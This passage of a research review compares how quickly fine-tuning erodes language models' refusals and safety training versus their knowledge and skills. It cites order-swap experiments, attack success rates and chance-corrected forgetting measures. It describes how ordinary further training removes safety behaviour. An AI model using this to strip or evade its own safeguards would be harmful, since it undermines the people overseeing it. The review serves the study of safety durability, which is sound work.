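increase = A × D^β / M^α + E

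D is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning dataset, M is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants that differ by subject. The exponent β ranged from 0.10 to 0.48, so ten times as much data multiplied the first term by between 1.3 and 3. The damage again grew more slowly than the amount of fine-tuning data. The formula predicted the final pretraining loss with an average error of 0.49%, but most of that loss was there before fine-tuning, so the percentage error in the predicted increase must be larger.

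The constant E was about 0.05 in nearly every subject. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which developers lower at the end of pretraining and raise again for fine-tuning. At the raised rate, continuing to train on the original data would also make the model slightly worse. A small part of the capability loss therefore doesn't depend on what the new data contain.

These results reflect the size of the dataset more than the number of training steps, because the group compared each run at the checkpoint that did best on new data. In a typical run, though, the pretraining loss rose throughout.

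#### Is forgetting the price of learning?

Kalajdzievski concluded that a model can't reach a given level of performance on new data without a corresponding amount of forgetting, and that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights would help. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) varied the learning rate and batch size instead. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two passes over 4,046 examples of using software tools.

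| Score | Original model | Higher learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵), batches of 64 | Lower learning rate (1 × 10⁻⁵), batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 0 | about 126 | about 506 |
| Tool use, the new task | 41.2% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
| IFEval, instruction-following | 73.3% | 40.1% | 69.9% |
| HumanEval, writing code | 64.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% |
| MMLU, knowledge | 71.8% | 70.5% | 71.6% |

The run with four times as many gradient steps learned almost as much as the other run and forgot far less, so a decay rate per step means little without the learning rate.

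Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs during training, but neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the linear relationship Kalajdzievski found, but the studies differ in setup and measure. Kalajdzievski reports no variation in the learning rate and measured prediction drift, which registers every change in the model's predictions. Joshi and colleagues used test scores, which change only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

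In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues taught the model to answer chemistry questions and then trained it on tool use. At the higher learning rate, the chemistry score began to collapse early in the second phase, so they concluded that training for less time would not have prevented this. Evidently a capability can fall steeply early in training, just as refusal can, at least if the model has only recently learned it.

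### Which skills fall first

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on five writing tasks in a row, from simplifying text to composing headlines. The training was much longer than the runs above, at least 9,000 gradient steps based on their stated settings. After each task, they tested knowledge with MMLU, reading comprehension with questions from school exams, and reasoning with six tests, mostly of common sense.

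The figures for relative forgetting are averages over the five checkpoints. BLOOMZ-7.1b, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, lost 26.8% of its score in reading comprehension, 18.4% in knowledge and 13.6% in reasoning. Alpaca-7b, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7b trained on general instructions, lost 18.1% in knowledge, 10.3% in reading comprehension and 7.6% in reasoning. LLaMA-7b lost between 31% and 35% in all three, and its scores dropped sharply during the first task. Reasoning fell least in every model, while reading comprehension fell most in BLOOMZ-7.1b and knowledge fell most in the other two.

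Much of this ordering comes from the tests. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and on the reading questions, but about 37% on the reasoning tests, because three of the six offer only two choices. Chance-corrected forgetting, which counts only the part of the score above guessing, gives a different picture of where the models ended up:

| Model and skill | Before | After five tasks | Relative forgetting | Chance-corrected forgetting |
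|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7.1b, knowledge | 33.1% | 25.6% | 23% | 92% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1b, reading | 48.8% | 33.1% | 32% | 66% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1b, reasoning | 59.2% | 49.2% | 17% | 44% |
| Alpaca-7b, knowledge | 39.3% | 29.9% | 24% | 66% |
| Alpaca-7b, reading | 44.5% | 37.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Alpaca-7b, reasoning | 60.1% | 53.7% | 11% | 27% |

Both models now lose the most in knowledge and the least in reasoning. But BLOOMZ's 92% loss is a drop of seven and a half points from a score only eight points above guessing. The models were weak by today's standards, and a score that starts so close to guessing is weak evidence of how fast a solid skill decays.

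The same problem affects Luo and colleagues' finding that bigger models forget more. Relative forgetting of knowledge rose from 9.5% in the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ to 18.4% in the largest one they tested. All sizes finished close to random guessing, so the bigger models lost more mainly because they started with higher scores. Bethune and colleagues found that bigger models forget less when they measured forgetting by pretraining loss, which isn't limited by a random-guessing score.

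### Items lost and items gained

An average score can stay steady while individual answers change, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) counts losses and gains separately. The study tested almost 30 pairs of models, one from before and one from after some further training, on the same questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. A question counts as lost if the answer went from right to wrong, and as gained if it went from wrong to right.

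Some of these flips are luck. A model that guesses when it doesn't know will get some questions right the first time and wrong the second, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the share they would expect from guessing alone:

items lost by luck = (1 − a₀) / (k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of choices. The first factor estimates how many correct answers were lucky guesses, and the second is the chance of being wrong later. If a model scores 60% both times on a four-choice test, luck alone makes it appear to lose 5.3% of the items and gain another 5.3%.

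All the models below had instruction fine-tuning or reasoning training before the additional training. The figures are percentages of all items, corrected for chance.

| Model after further training | New training | All items: lost | All items: gained | Math: lost | Math: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s1.1 (7B) | small set of reasoning examples | 7.7 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
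| OpenThinker3 (7B) | large, broad set of reasoning examples | 8.4 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 14.7 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | large set of coding examples | 17.7 | 6.7 | 16.6 | 10.4 |

OpenThinker3 looks slightly better overall than its predecessor, yet it got wrong about one in seven of the items that the earlier model had answered correctly without guessing. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left INTELLECT-2 largely unchanged, but 1.3% of its items still flipped from right to wrong, which suggests how much of OpenThinker3's loss could be noise.

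Net scores can understate losses on open-ended questions too. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), fine-tuning on math problems lowered Qwen-2-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. The net loss was 6.5 points, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have changed from wrong to right.

What a model forgets depends heavily on what the new data leave out. OpenThinker3 lost 6% of what the earlier model knew in math, 9% in logic and 13% in the liberal arts, which is consistent with training on reasoning examples. Nemotron lost between 23% and 27% in each of these areas. Harmon and colleagues' broad categories need careful interpretation, however. The largest losses were often in "culture", which has only two tests, one on sports and one on movie recommendations, and the "knowledge" category includes a test of counting objects.

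*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate for individual facts. The researchers taught a model to match biological terms with their database codes and tracked the matches it already knew. The model forgot those included in the training data at about a tenth of the rate of those left out (hazard ratio 0.10). A term's frequency in pretraining text made no significant difference. Ordinary fine-tuning data leave out nearly everything a model knows and usually contain no refusals.

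### Instruction-following and the form of the answer

In Joshi and colleagues' higher-learning-rate run, the model lost 45% of its IFEval score and under 2% of its MMLU score. Correcting the MMLU score for guessing raises that drop to only about 3%. Instruction-following can evidently decay much faster than knowledge in the same model over the same number of steps.

One reason instruction-following falls is that fine-tuning also teaches the model an answer format. Suppose that every training example ends in a short, structured tool call. The model can lower its loss by learning which tool to call, but also by making short, structured answers more likely after any prompt. Nothing in the data penalizes this second change, because no example requires a longer answer. When an IFEval prompt then requires a letter of at least 300 words, the model writes something brief and fails.

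A model can keep its knowledge intact while getting worse at presenting it. MMLU is less exposed to this problem because Joshi and colleagues scored it by restricting the model to the listed options, so the model didn't have to write a free-form answer.

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers on IFEval fell from 1,721 characters to 572 after one ordinary fine-tuning run. The paper suggests that part of the drop in score reflects this change in writing, while the rest may be real loss of knowledge.

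Harmon and colleagues found the same thing when they read individual answers. Models trained on code would answer a factual question and then continue with a program, or put the answer inside Python code. When multiple-choice options were numbers, some models gave the number instead of the option's letter. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed most of the apparent forgetting in one set of coding models. Those models still had the knowledge, but the original prompt had not elicited it.

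If a model keeps answering in the wrong format, the points it loses for that on a knowledge test are a measurement error. On IFEval they reflect a real decline in instruction-following, because IFEval mostly tests whether the model writes in the requested form. Refusal also depends on what the model writes, so IFEval is a closer comparison for refusal than MMLU.

Format may not explain every loss in free-form answers. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for about 190 steps on 1,501 bar exam questions with explanations. IFEval fell from 73.3% to 50.4% and MATH from 72.3% to 52.9%, while MMLU barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.6%. Format may account for part of the MATH drop, because the grader checks for a boxed final answer and the bar exam training taught the model to put answers between tags.

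But the group also tried self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own generated answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. Trained this way on the same questions, the model lost only about two points on MATH but still lost 23 on IFEval, so instruction-following can decay even when mathematical reasoning barely changes.

Across the three new tasks, training at the highest learning rate lowered the average score by 20 to 49 points on free-form tests and by 3 to 8 points on fixed-choice tests. The free-form group included two safety tests, so the comparison reflects safety behavior as well as capabilities.

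### When capabilities rise, and when they collapse

Further training can also improve some skills it doesn't target while weakening others. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, using settings chosen to preserve old skills, its coding score rose from 60.1% to 65.9%, but its IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 64.2% in the same run.

Gains are larger when the starting model has had no instruction training. Harmon and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on worked reasoning. The DeepSeek version gained 35.0% of the math items and lost 3.3%. They attribute much of this kind of gain to better instruction-following, which lets the model show what it already knew. An aligned model has less to gain that way, so we shouldn't expect continued fine-tuning to improve it this much.

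Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. With a high learning rate and large batches, its MMLU score rose by 9.3 points, but its average on five other tests, two of them about safety, fell from 56.3% to 23.3%. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, its MMLU score rose more, by 12.1 points, and its average on the other tests improved slightly, to 56.8%.

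OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on math, is the most extreme case in Harmon and colleagues' data. Compared with the base version of Llama 3.1, it lost 28.8% of all items and gained 4.2%. It lost 17.1% of the math items, more than half of those the base model really knew. Training on math is unlikely to make a model forget that much math. More plausibly, the model stopped answering multiple-choice questions in the format the scoring program expected.

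## Experiments that swap the order of safety and capability training

An aligned model learns refusal later than most of its knowledge, and from far less data. If refusal then decays faster, the reason could be the kind of behavior it is, how recently the model learned it, or how much data the model learned it from. An order-swap experiment removes the last two explanations. Researchers teach one copy of a model a safety task and then a capability task, teach another copy the same tasks in the reverse order, and compare how much each copy forgets of its first task.

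### Nine pairs of tasks

Ung and colleagues ran this experiment on the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no instruction or safety training. They combined three safety tasks and three capability tasks into nine pairs and trained the model on each pair in both orders. Every task got 2,261 examples and 100 gradient steps, and they repeated the training with three random seeds. (The paper's own list of datasets gives 6,306 examples for SaFeRDialogues, one of the safety sets, so the match may not be exact.)

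In all nine pairs, the model forgot the safety task more than the capability task. These are the points lost on the first task during training on the second:

| Task learned first | Average loss over nine pairs | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17.9 | 0.84 | 46.85 |
| Capability | 3.8 | a gain of about 1 | 16.87 |

On average, the safety tasks lost nearly five times as many points as the capability tasks, though the raw points aren't adjusted for how much of each score a model could get by guessing. The gap varies widely between pairs. In the pair where the safety task lost only 0.84 points, the capability task gained at most about a point, so the two orders differed by less than two points.

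The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the pairs reuse the same six tasks. If the pairs were independent and each equally likely to go either way, this result would happen by chance once in 512 tries. But if some tasks are just easier to forget than others, the result means that the three safety tasks were the three easiest to forget of the six, which would be true of three tasks picked at random one time in 20.

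*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* also reports that the models lost more of their safety training about certain groups than about others, so an average safety score can understate the damage for some groups.

### Sharp and flat minima

Ung and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the shape of the loss around the weights that the first task leaves behind. The argument is short:

1. Training on the first task brings the weights, w, close to a minimum of that task's loss, L. Training on the second task then moves them by some amount Δ.
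2. For a small move, the first task's loss changes by about g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. Here g is the gradient of the first task's loss at w, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. At a minimum g is zero, so only the second term is left. It can be at most ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction.

This gives the approximation

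increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights moved)² × (curvature of the minimum)

If the weights move by the same amount away from two tasks' minima, and one minimum is four times as sharp as the other, the loss on the task with the sharper minimum rises four times as much. Theories of how models lose alignment that use the Fisher matrix, an approximation of curvature, are based on the same idea.

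Ung and colleagues estimated the curvatures and found that two of the three safety tasks sat in sharper minima than the capability tasks. Curvature also predicted forgetting, accounting for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85).

However, that fit covers only six tasks. Treating them as six independent points gives a 95% confidence interval for R² of roughly 0.2 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. Each curvature estimate also uses only 50 examples. Small samples overestimate the steepest curvature on average, and the error is likely to be larger for tasks whose examples vary a lot. It is also unclear whether 100 training steps are enough to reach a minimum, which the third step of the argument requires.

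The third safety task is a bigger difficulty. Its minimum wasn't especially sharp, yet the model forgot it more than the capability task in all three of its pairs, so something besides curvature must have contributed. One candidate is the other term in the formula, the distance the weights moved. How much a model forgets of a safety task depends on how far *capability* training moves the weights, and vice versa. If capability training moved them further, the model would forget more of the safety task even if the curvatures were identical.

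### From classifying text to refusing requests

The safety tasks in this experiment were mostly classification, in which the model labels a text, and this is a different behavior from refusal. A model could lose its ability to label toxic comments and still refuse to write them, or the reverse. The first-tokens explanation of why refusal falls so quickly also doesn't apply here, because a base model has no stock apology to unlearn.

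By starting from a base model, Ung and colleagues could give safety and capability equal amounts of training. This also limits the experiment, because the resulting model was unlike any aligned model that a developer would release.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) is the closest follow-up on aligned models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and 936 gradient steps. They tried all six task orders and measured the attack success rate on 240 HarmBench prompts after every stage. They also ran a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

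| Model | Attack success before | After three tasks (average) | Range over six orders | Share of safe responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% | 7% |

Every training order made every model less safe, but Mistral's and Llama's scores on the new tasks fell only slightly, by an average of at most 2.3 points between each task's best score and the end of the chain.

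The comparison is slightly unfair to safety, because the original safety training was followed by three stages of further training and a new task by only one or two. After the first stage, the attack success rate rose by another 10.4 points on Llama but only 4.4 on Mistral, where individual orders ranged from a fall of 7.5 points to a rise of 17. Llama still shows a clear gap between safety and the new tasks when only these later stages are counted, but Mistral's gap is too small to rely on. Both models lost most of their safety in the first stage, similar to the steep early fall in some of the single-task runs.

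The order of the new tasks also mattered a great deal. Science questions raised Llama's attack success rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but chains that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%. Some stages partly restored safety. In one order, Mistral's attack success rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during training on code. Any single chain, including a two-task one, is therefore unreliable evidence of how much a given task erodes safety.

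These runs are only half of an order swap, since none of them puts safety training last. Unlike the nine pairs, though, they show what happens when one capability task follows another. The code score had just risen from under 10 to over 50 on a 100-point scale of text similarity, and the models kept nearly all of that gain, so recently learned behavior is evidently not always fragile.

#### A general loss of refusal

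Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested how often the models refused harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Llama refused 72.4% of the prompts in one such set at first, and 12.3% after training on three ordinary tasks. In relative terms, these mistaken refusals fell by 83%, while its safe responses to harmful requests fell by only 29%.

So a general readiness to refuse eroded fastest, and most of the loss on this test was an improvement. The same shift probably explains some of what researchers count as a decline in safety on harmful prompts. It can't explain the nine pairs, though, because refusing plays no part in labeling text.

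### Putting safety last

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the other order on an aligned model, with capability training first and safety training second. Another group had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to produce the reasoning model s1.1-7B. Xie and colleagues then gave s1.1-7B safety training with each of three datasets.

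The reasoning training lowered the average share of safe responses on three tests from 82.8% to 38.3%, a relative loss of 54%. The safety training raised it to at least 98%, but lowered average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 40.7%, 21.1% or 18.5%, depending on the dataset. Those are relative losses of 30%, 63% and 68%. So in two cases out of three, safety training reduced reasoning accuracy by a larger percentage than reasoning training had reduced safety.

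This loss is far larger than the 3.8 points that capability tasks lost in the nine pairs. The two steps of the chain used different data and settings, so it isn't a controlled swap, but it does show that a capability can decline more than safety. The worst dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a very short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. A model that solves problems by reasoning at length may learn from these examples to stop early. When Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them, average reasoning accuracy ended at 48.7% instead of 18.5%, and 96.3% of responses were still safe. Much of the reasoning loss therefore came from how the safety data were written. The method of updating the weights also mattered. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA avoids the reasoning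 loss that comes with full fine-tuning.

### Preference training points the other way

Two order-swap experiments on aligned models used DPO instead of imitation, and in both of them safety was the more durable side.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models that act as agents, taking several steps with simulated tools. Safety here mostly means acting carefully rather than refusing. In one task, the agent is told to increase a patient's dose of a drug but isn't given the new dose. A safe agent checks or asks before changing anything. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

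Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training:

persistence of safety = (S→H − H) / (S − H)

S, H and S→H are the safety scores of models trained on safety, on helpfulness, and on safety and then helpfulness. A value of 1 means the second stage did no harm, and 0 means it erased the first stage's effect. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, the matching figure for helpfulness was only 0.11 at one training setting and 0.04 at the other.

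DPO penalizes drift from the model's starting point, but this does not readily explain why safety persisted. Plaut points out that the penalty applied to both stages, and the first stage moved the models much further. Plaut couldn't rule out a more worrying possibility, that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would have left safety intact however durable it was. The starting scores make this plausible. With one of the two judges, the four original models scored between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness but only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety, so they had much less room to become more helpful than to become safer.

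In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several datasets that pair better and worse answers. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs for which the trained model favors the better answer more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change, so the gain is the amount above 50%.

| Dataset | Learned first | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Share of gain lost |
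|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 33% |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 66% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | none |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 57% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 17% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 56% |

The second stage in each row trains on the other objective from the same dataset. Helpfulness declined more than harmlessness in both PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. But HelpSteer2, which has no safety objective here, shows a similar asymmetry, so a difference between the two orders isn't by itself evidence about safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, the model retained the objective it had learned more strongly. That can't explain the HH-RLHF result, because the two objectives started at almost the same level. In a fourth dataset, which paired instruction-following with honesty,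 training on either objective improved the other.

During the second stage, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the new and old objectives. Their cosine similarity was between −0.007 and 0.028 in every run, so they were nearly perpendicular rather than opposed. This is some evidence against a direct conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, at least in DPO. The evidence is limited because two unrelated directions among 84 million trained weights are almost always nearly perpendicular, and small conflicts can add up over many steps.

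These scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers. The model never had to respond to a harmful request, so we don't know whether its refusals survived as well as its preferences did.

### Unsafe behavior is easy to forget too

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, found that unsafe behavior was no more durable than safe behavior, contrary to what we would expect if safety were fragile by nature. They first trained LLaMA-7B on safe examples, then on 5,000 mixed examples, half of them unsafe and the rest either safe or unrelated to safety, such as reading-comprehension questions. Finally, they trained it on safe examples again and tracked how well it could still reproduce the text of each kind of mixed example.

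The model forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the rest, and its behavior changed in the same way. On a test of social stereotypes, where 0 means no bias, training on the mixed data had raised its score from 0.00 to 0.57, and the last stage lowered it to 0.01. The mixed data had also raised its reading-comprehension score from 45.7 to 82.4, and the last stage lowered it only to 75.7. The model therefore lost 98% of the bias it had picked up, but only 18% of its gain in reading comprehension.

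This is the opposite of what the nine pairs might suggest, and the obvious explanation is that the last stage trained the model directly against the unsafe examples. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing which kind of safety the last stage covered. When a model that had learned toxic text was then trained on nontoxic text, its forgetting rate for the toxic examples was around 60% after 1,000 steps. When it was trained on unbiased answers about stereotypes instead, the rate was 19%, about the same as the 20.6% for examples unrelated to safety. The forgetting rate for toxic examples was unusually high only when the new data contradicted them.

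The gap also widened with model size and was absent in the smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 334 million weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling examples apart by meaning, and so overwrite the contradicted ones more selectively.

One result in the paper's appendix doesn't fit the explanation that models forget the examples that later training contradicts. When the last stage used toxic text, the model should have forgotten nontoxic examples most, but it again forgot toxic examples more. Toxic text may just be harder to retain, perhaps because it is less predictable.

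Training on safe data suppressed the bias but did not make the model forget it. When Zhao and colleagues alternated between mixed and safe data, the bias came back almost immediately each time they returned to the mixed data, and it grew worse over the long run. Refusals that disappear within a few steps of fine-tuning may be recoverable in the same way.

### Safety, or anything learned recently?

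Non-safety skills from the fine-tuning stage can also fade quickly. In *Forget About It* (2025), models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights learned to simplify text, then kept getting worse at it as they trained on a series of other language tasks. But the code skill that Mistral and Llama learned just as recently hardly declined. Recency may make a behavior vulnerable, but it can't explain why safety declined more in the nine pairs, where both kinds of task were equally recent.

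Contradiction better explains the results for refusal and for Zhao and colleagues' unsafe examples. It seems a poor explanation for the nine pairs, because learning an ordinary capability doesn't obviously contradict labeling text as toxic.

That leaves the particular tasks. *Demystifying forgetting in language model fine-tuning with statistical analysis of example associations* found that the amount of forgetting can often be approximated by multiplying two contributions, one from the old example and one from the new task. If that holds here, then

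forgetting of safety = (fragility of safety) × (disruption from capability training)

forgetting of capability = (fragility of capability) × (disruption from safety training)

If safety declines more after capability training than capabilities decline after safety training, safety may be more fragile, or capability training may be more disruptive. Swapping the order can't separate these explanations because it changes both what is learned first and what training follows. Training on the same six tasks in every combination, including safety after safety and capability after capability, would separate them, but the nine pairs only combine safety tasks with capability tasks.

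## Safety and capability scores of the same fine-tuned models

Ung and colleagues got a fair comparison of safety and capability by starting from a base model that nobody would release. But a developer starts from a released, aligned model and needs to know how one run of further training affects both. Few studies test both on the same model, and most of those test it only before and after training. Those measurements can show which had declined more by the end, but not which fell first or whether stopping earlier or later would have reversed the order.

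The losses below are relative forgetting unless stated otherwise.

### CapTrack

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. The researchers took seven aligned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, and trained each for one pass on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. The legal data came from mixtures that Thomson Reuters, where some of the researchers work, developed for industrial use. One set of runs used instruction fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, and another used DPO on 126,000 pairs of answers. The researchers compared each trained model with its original on adapted versions of 28 benchmarks. To measure refusal, they gave the models 200 HarmBench requests and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer was a refusal.

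#### Losses under DPO

After DPO on legal data, refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in the Llama models and by 1.1% in the Qwen models. For a model that refused all 200 requests at first, that would mean about 14 and about 2 fewer refusals, respectively. The Qwen drop is too small to count as a loss, because the relative changes typically differed by 1.1 percentage points when Thede and colleagues repeated their measurements with other judge models.

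DPO lowered the Llama models' reasoning score by only 1.2% and left knowledge largely intact in all three families. The average loss across all capabilities was about 2.4%. Refusal in Llama fell roughly six times as much as reasoning and three times as much as the average capability.

Some other skills declined as much, though. Multilingual accuracy fell by about 9%, mainly because of Llama and Qwen, and answers became up to 6.7% shorter. In Qwen, software tool use fell by 5.3%, nearly five times as much as refusal did. Refusal ranged from one of the more fragile behaviors to one of the sturdier ones, depending on the model family.

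#### Losses under instruction fine-tuning

Instruction fine-tuning did much more damage. The knowledge score fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of its arithmetic and programming tests. Instruction-following fell by 13.5% in Llama but by only 2.1% in Qwen and 2.9% in Gemma. Multilingual accuracy fell by as much as 29.4%, in Llama, and answer length by as much as 39.3%, in Gemma. Gemma models also used formatting such as bullet points and tables 46.5% less often.

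Thede and colleagues report refusal losses only for DPO, the gentler method, so the 7.1% loss of refusal is best compared with other losses under DPO. Comparing it with the numbers above could overstate how well safety held up. In a controlled comparison with the same amount of data and the same learning rate, instruction fine-tuning lowered the average score by 12.7% and DPO by 2.7%. Refusal of unsafe requests may well have dropped further under instruction fine-tuning too, as most other scores did.

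One kind of refusal became more common after instruction fine-tuning. The researchers removed the question from the end of some long prompts and kept the rest of the text. Fine-tuned Llama models attempted an answer to these prompts 17.5% less often, and Gemma models 54.9% less often. CapTrack counts this as forgetting, but declining a prompt that contains no question is arguably sensible. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs, mistaken refusals of harmless requests mostly disappeared after further training. Further training evidently doesn't affect all kinds of refusal in the same way.

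#### Data, size and the relative measure

When Thede and colleagues trained their mid-sized models on Tulu 3, a public general-purpose dataset, refusal of unsafe requests fell further than it had with the legal mixture, so the damage was not specific to legal data. Some other skills improved and others declined.

In CapTrack, which includes models of 70 and 80 billion weights, the loss of refusal didn't clearly depend on model size either. Most of the evidence on refusal in earlier sections comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so it can't rule out that larger models retain their safety training better.

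Relative losses make skills that start high look more stable. A fall of five points is 5.3% of a score of 95 but 10% of a score of 50. Thede and colleagues point out that this is a problem for comparing model families, and it also affects comparisons between skills. Aligned models often start with high refusal rates, so a relative measure can make refusal look steadier than a difficult skill that lost the same number of points.

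### From 25 gradient steps to 1,250

The instruction fine-tuning runs in CapTrack used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Guo and colleagues used a rate 50 times as high for full fine-tuning and saw far larger drops in scores. Their short runs, described at the start, made five passes over 100 Alpaca examples, or 25 gradient steps. They also made five passes over 5,000 examples, or 1,250 steps. These are separate runs, so their results don't form a single curve, but no other study here reports both safety and old capabilities at two lengths of training.

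In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 75.4% after the short run and 71.2% after the long one. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.6% before training to 55.0% after the short run and 28.0% after the long one, three points above guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed the same pattern less severely. Its attack success rate was 63.6% after the short run and 57.9% after the long one, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and then 50.6%.

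Refusal therefore fell first, and knowledge fell later. Llama's rate of safe responses was probably close to its minimum after 25 steps. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in the same benchmark. They used a different model and a different judge, but their result suggests that a model with an attack success rate above 70% has little of its safety training left.

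Correcting MMLU for guessing changes the result of the long run:

- After 25 steps, Llama had lost 74% of its safe responses and 31% of its knowledge above chance.
- After 1,250 steps, it had lost 69% of its safe responses and 93% of its knowledge above chance.

A researcher who tested only the model from the long run could conclude that knowledge is the more fragile of the two. The order stayed the same in Qwen, with losses of 55% and 48% after the long run.

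The small recovery in safety between the short and long runs may not be real. An attack counts as successful only if the model writes something harmful, and a model whose knowledge has collapsed might fail to do that even when it no longer refuses.

Knowledge, like refusal, fell fastest at the start. The short run had 2% as many steps as the long one, but it produced a third of the long run's MMLU loss in Llama and about a fifth in Qwen. Refusal's early fall was deeper, with nearly all of the damage done within the first 25 steps.

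#### With LoRA

LoRA training reduced safety much more than capability in Llama, but not in Qwen. After training on 5,000 examples, Llama had lost 41% of its safe responses and 5% of its MMLU score. Qwen's attack success rate rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%, a loss of 2.0% of its safe responses, while its MMLU score fell by 3.5%. Both models lost most of their safe responses in 25 steps of full fine-tuning, so a model that loses much more safety than capability in one training setup may not do so in another.

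#### Skills taught just beforehand

Guo and colleagues also have some evidence on whether refusal is fragile only because models learn it late. They gave copies of both models extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, which brought the attack success rate to zero. They trained other copies on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, or on MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles. Then they fine-tuned every copy on 100 Alpaca examples.

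| Taught just beforehand | Llama-3.1-8B: share lost | Qwen2.5-7B: share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 68% |
| SciQ | 15% | 5% |
| MUSE-News | 14% | 4% |

The extra training on SciQ taught the models almost nothing. Llama's score fell from 92.6% to 90.9% during it, and Qwen's rose by two points from an already high level. The test therefore measured mostly old knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence that recently reinforced refusals were at least four times as fragile as recently reinforced knowledge.

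Qwen on MUSE-News is the one clear case of new learning. Its score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 and then fell to 37.9, so the model kept about four fifths of the gain. The extra safety training had lowered Qwen's attack success rate by 7.3 points, but the 100 Alpaca examples raised it by 67.5, erasing that improvement and most of the safety the model had started with. So recency is a poor explanation for the whole gap, at least with this learning rate.

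### Runs in which capabilities fell and refusal held

#### TRACE

An early study that measured both safety and capability reported the opposite result. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained five aligned models on eight tasks in a row, including classifying Chinese social media posts, completing Python code, answering arithmetic questions and simplifying German news. Each task had 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning on all eight tasks took about 1,100 gradient steps at their settings.

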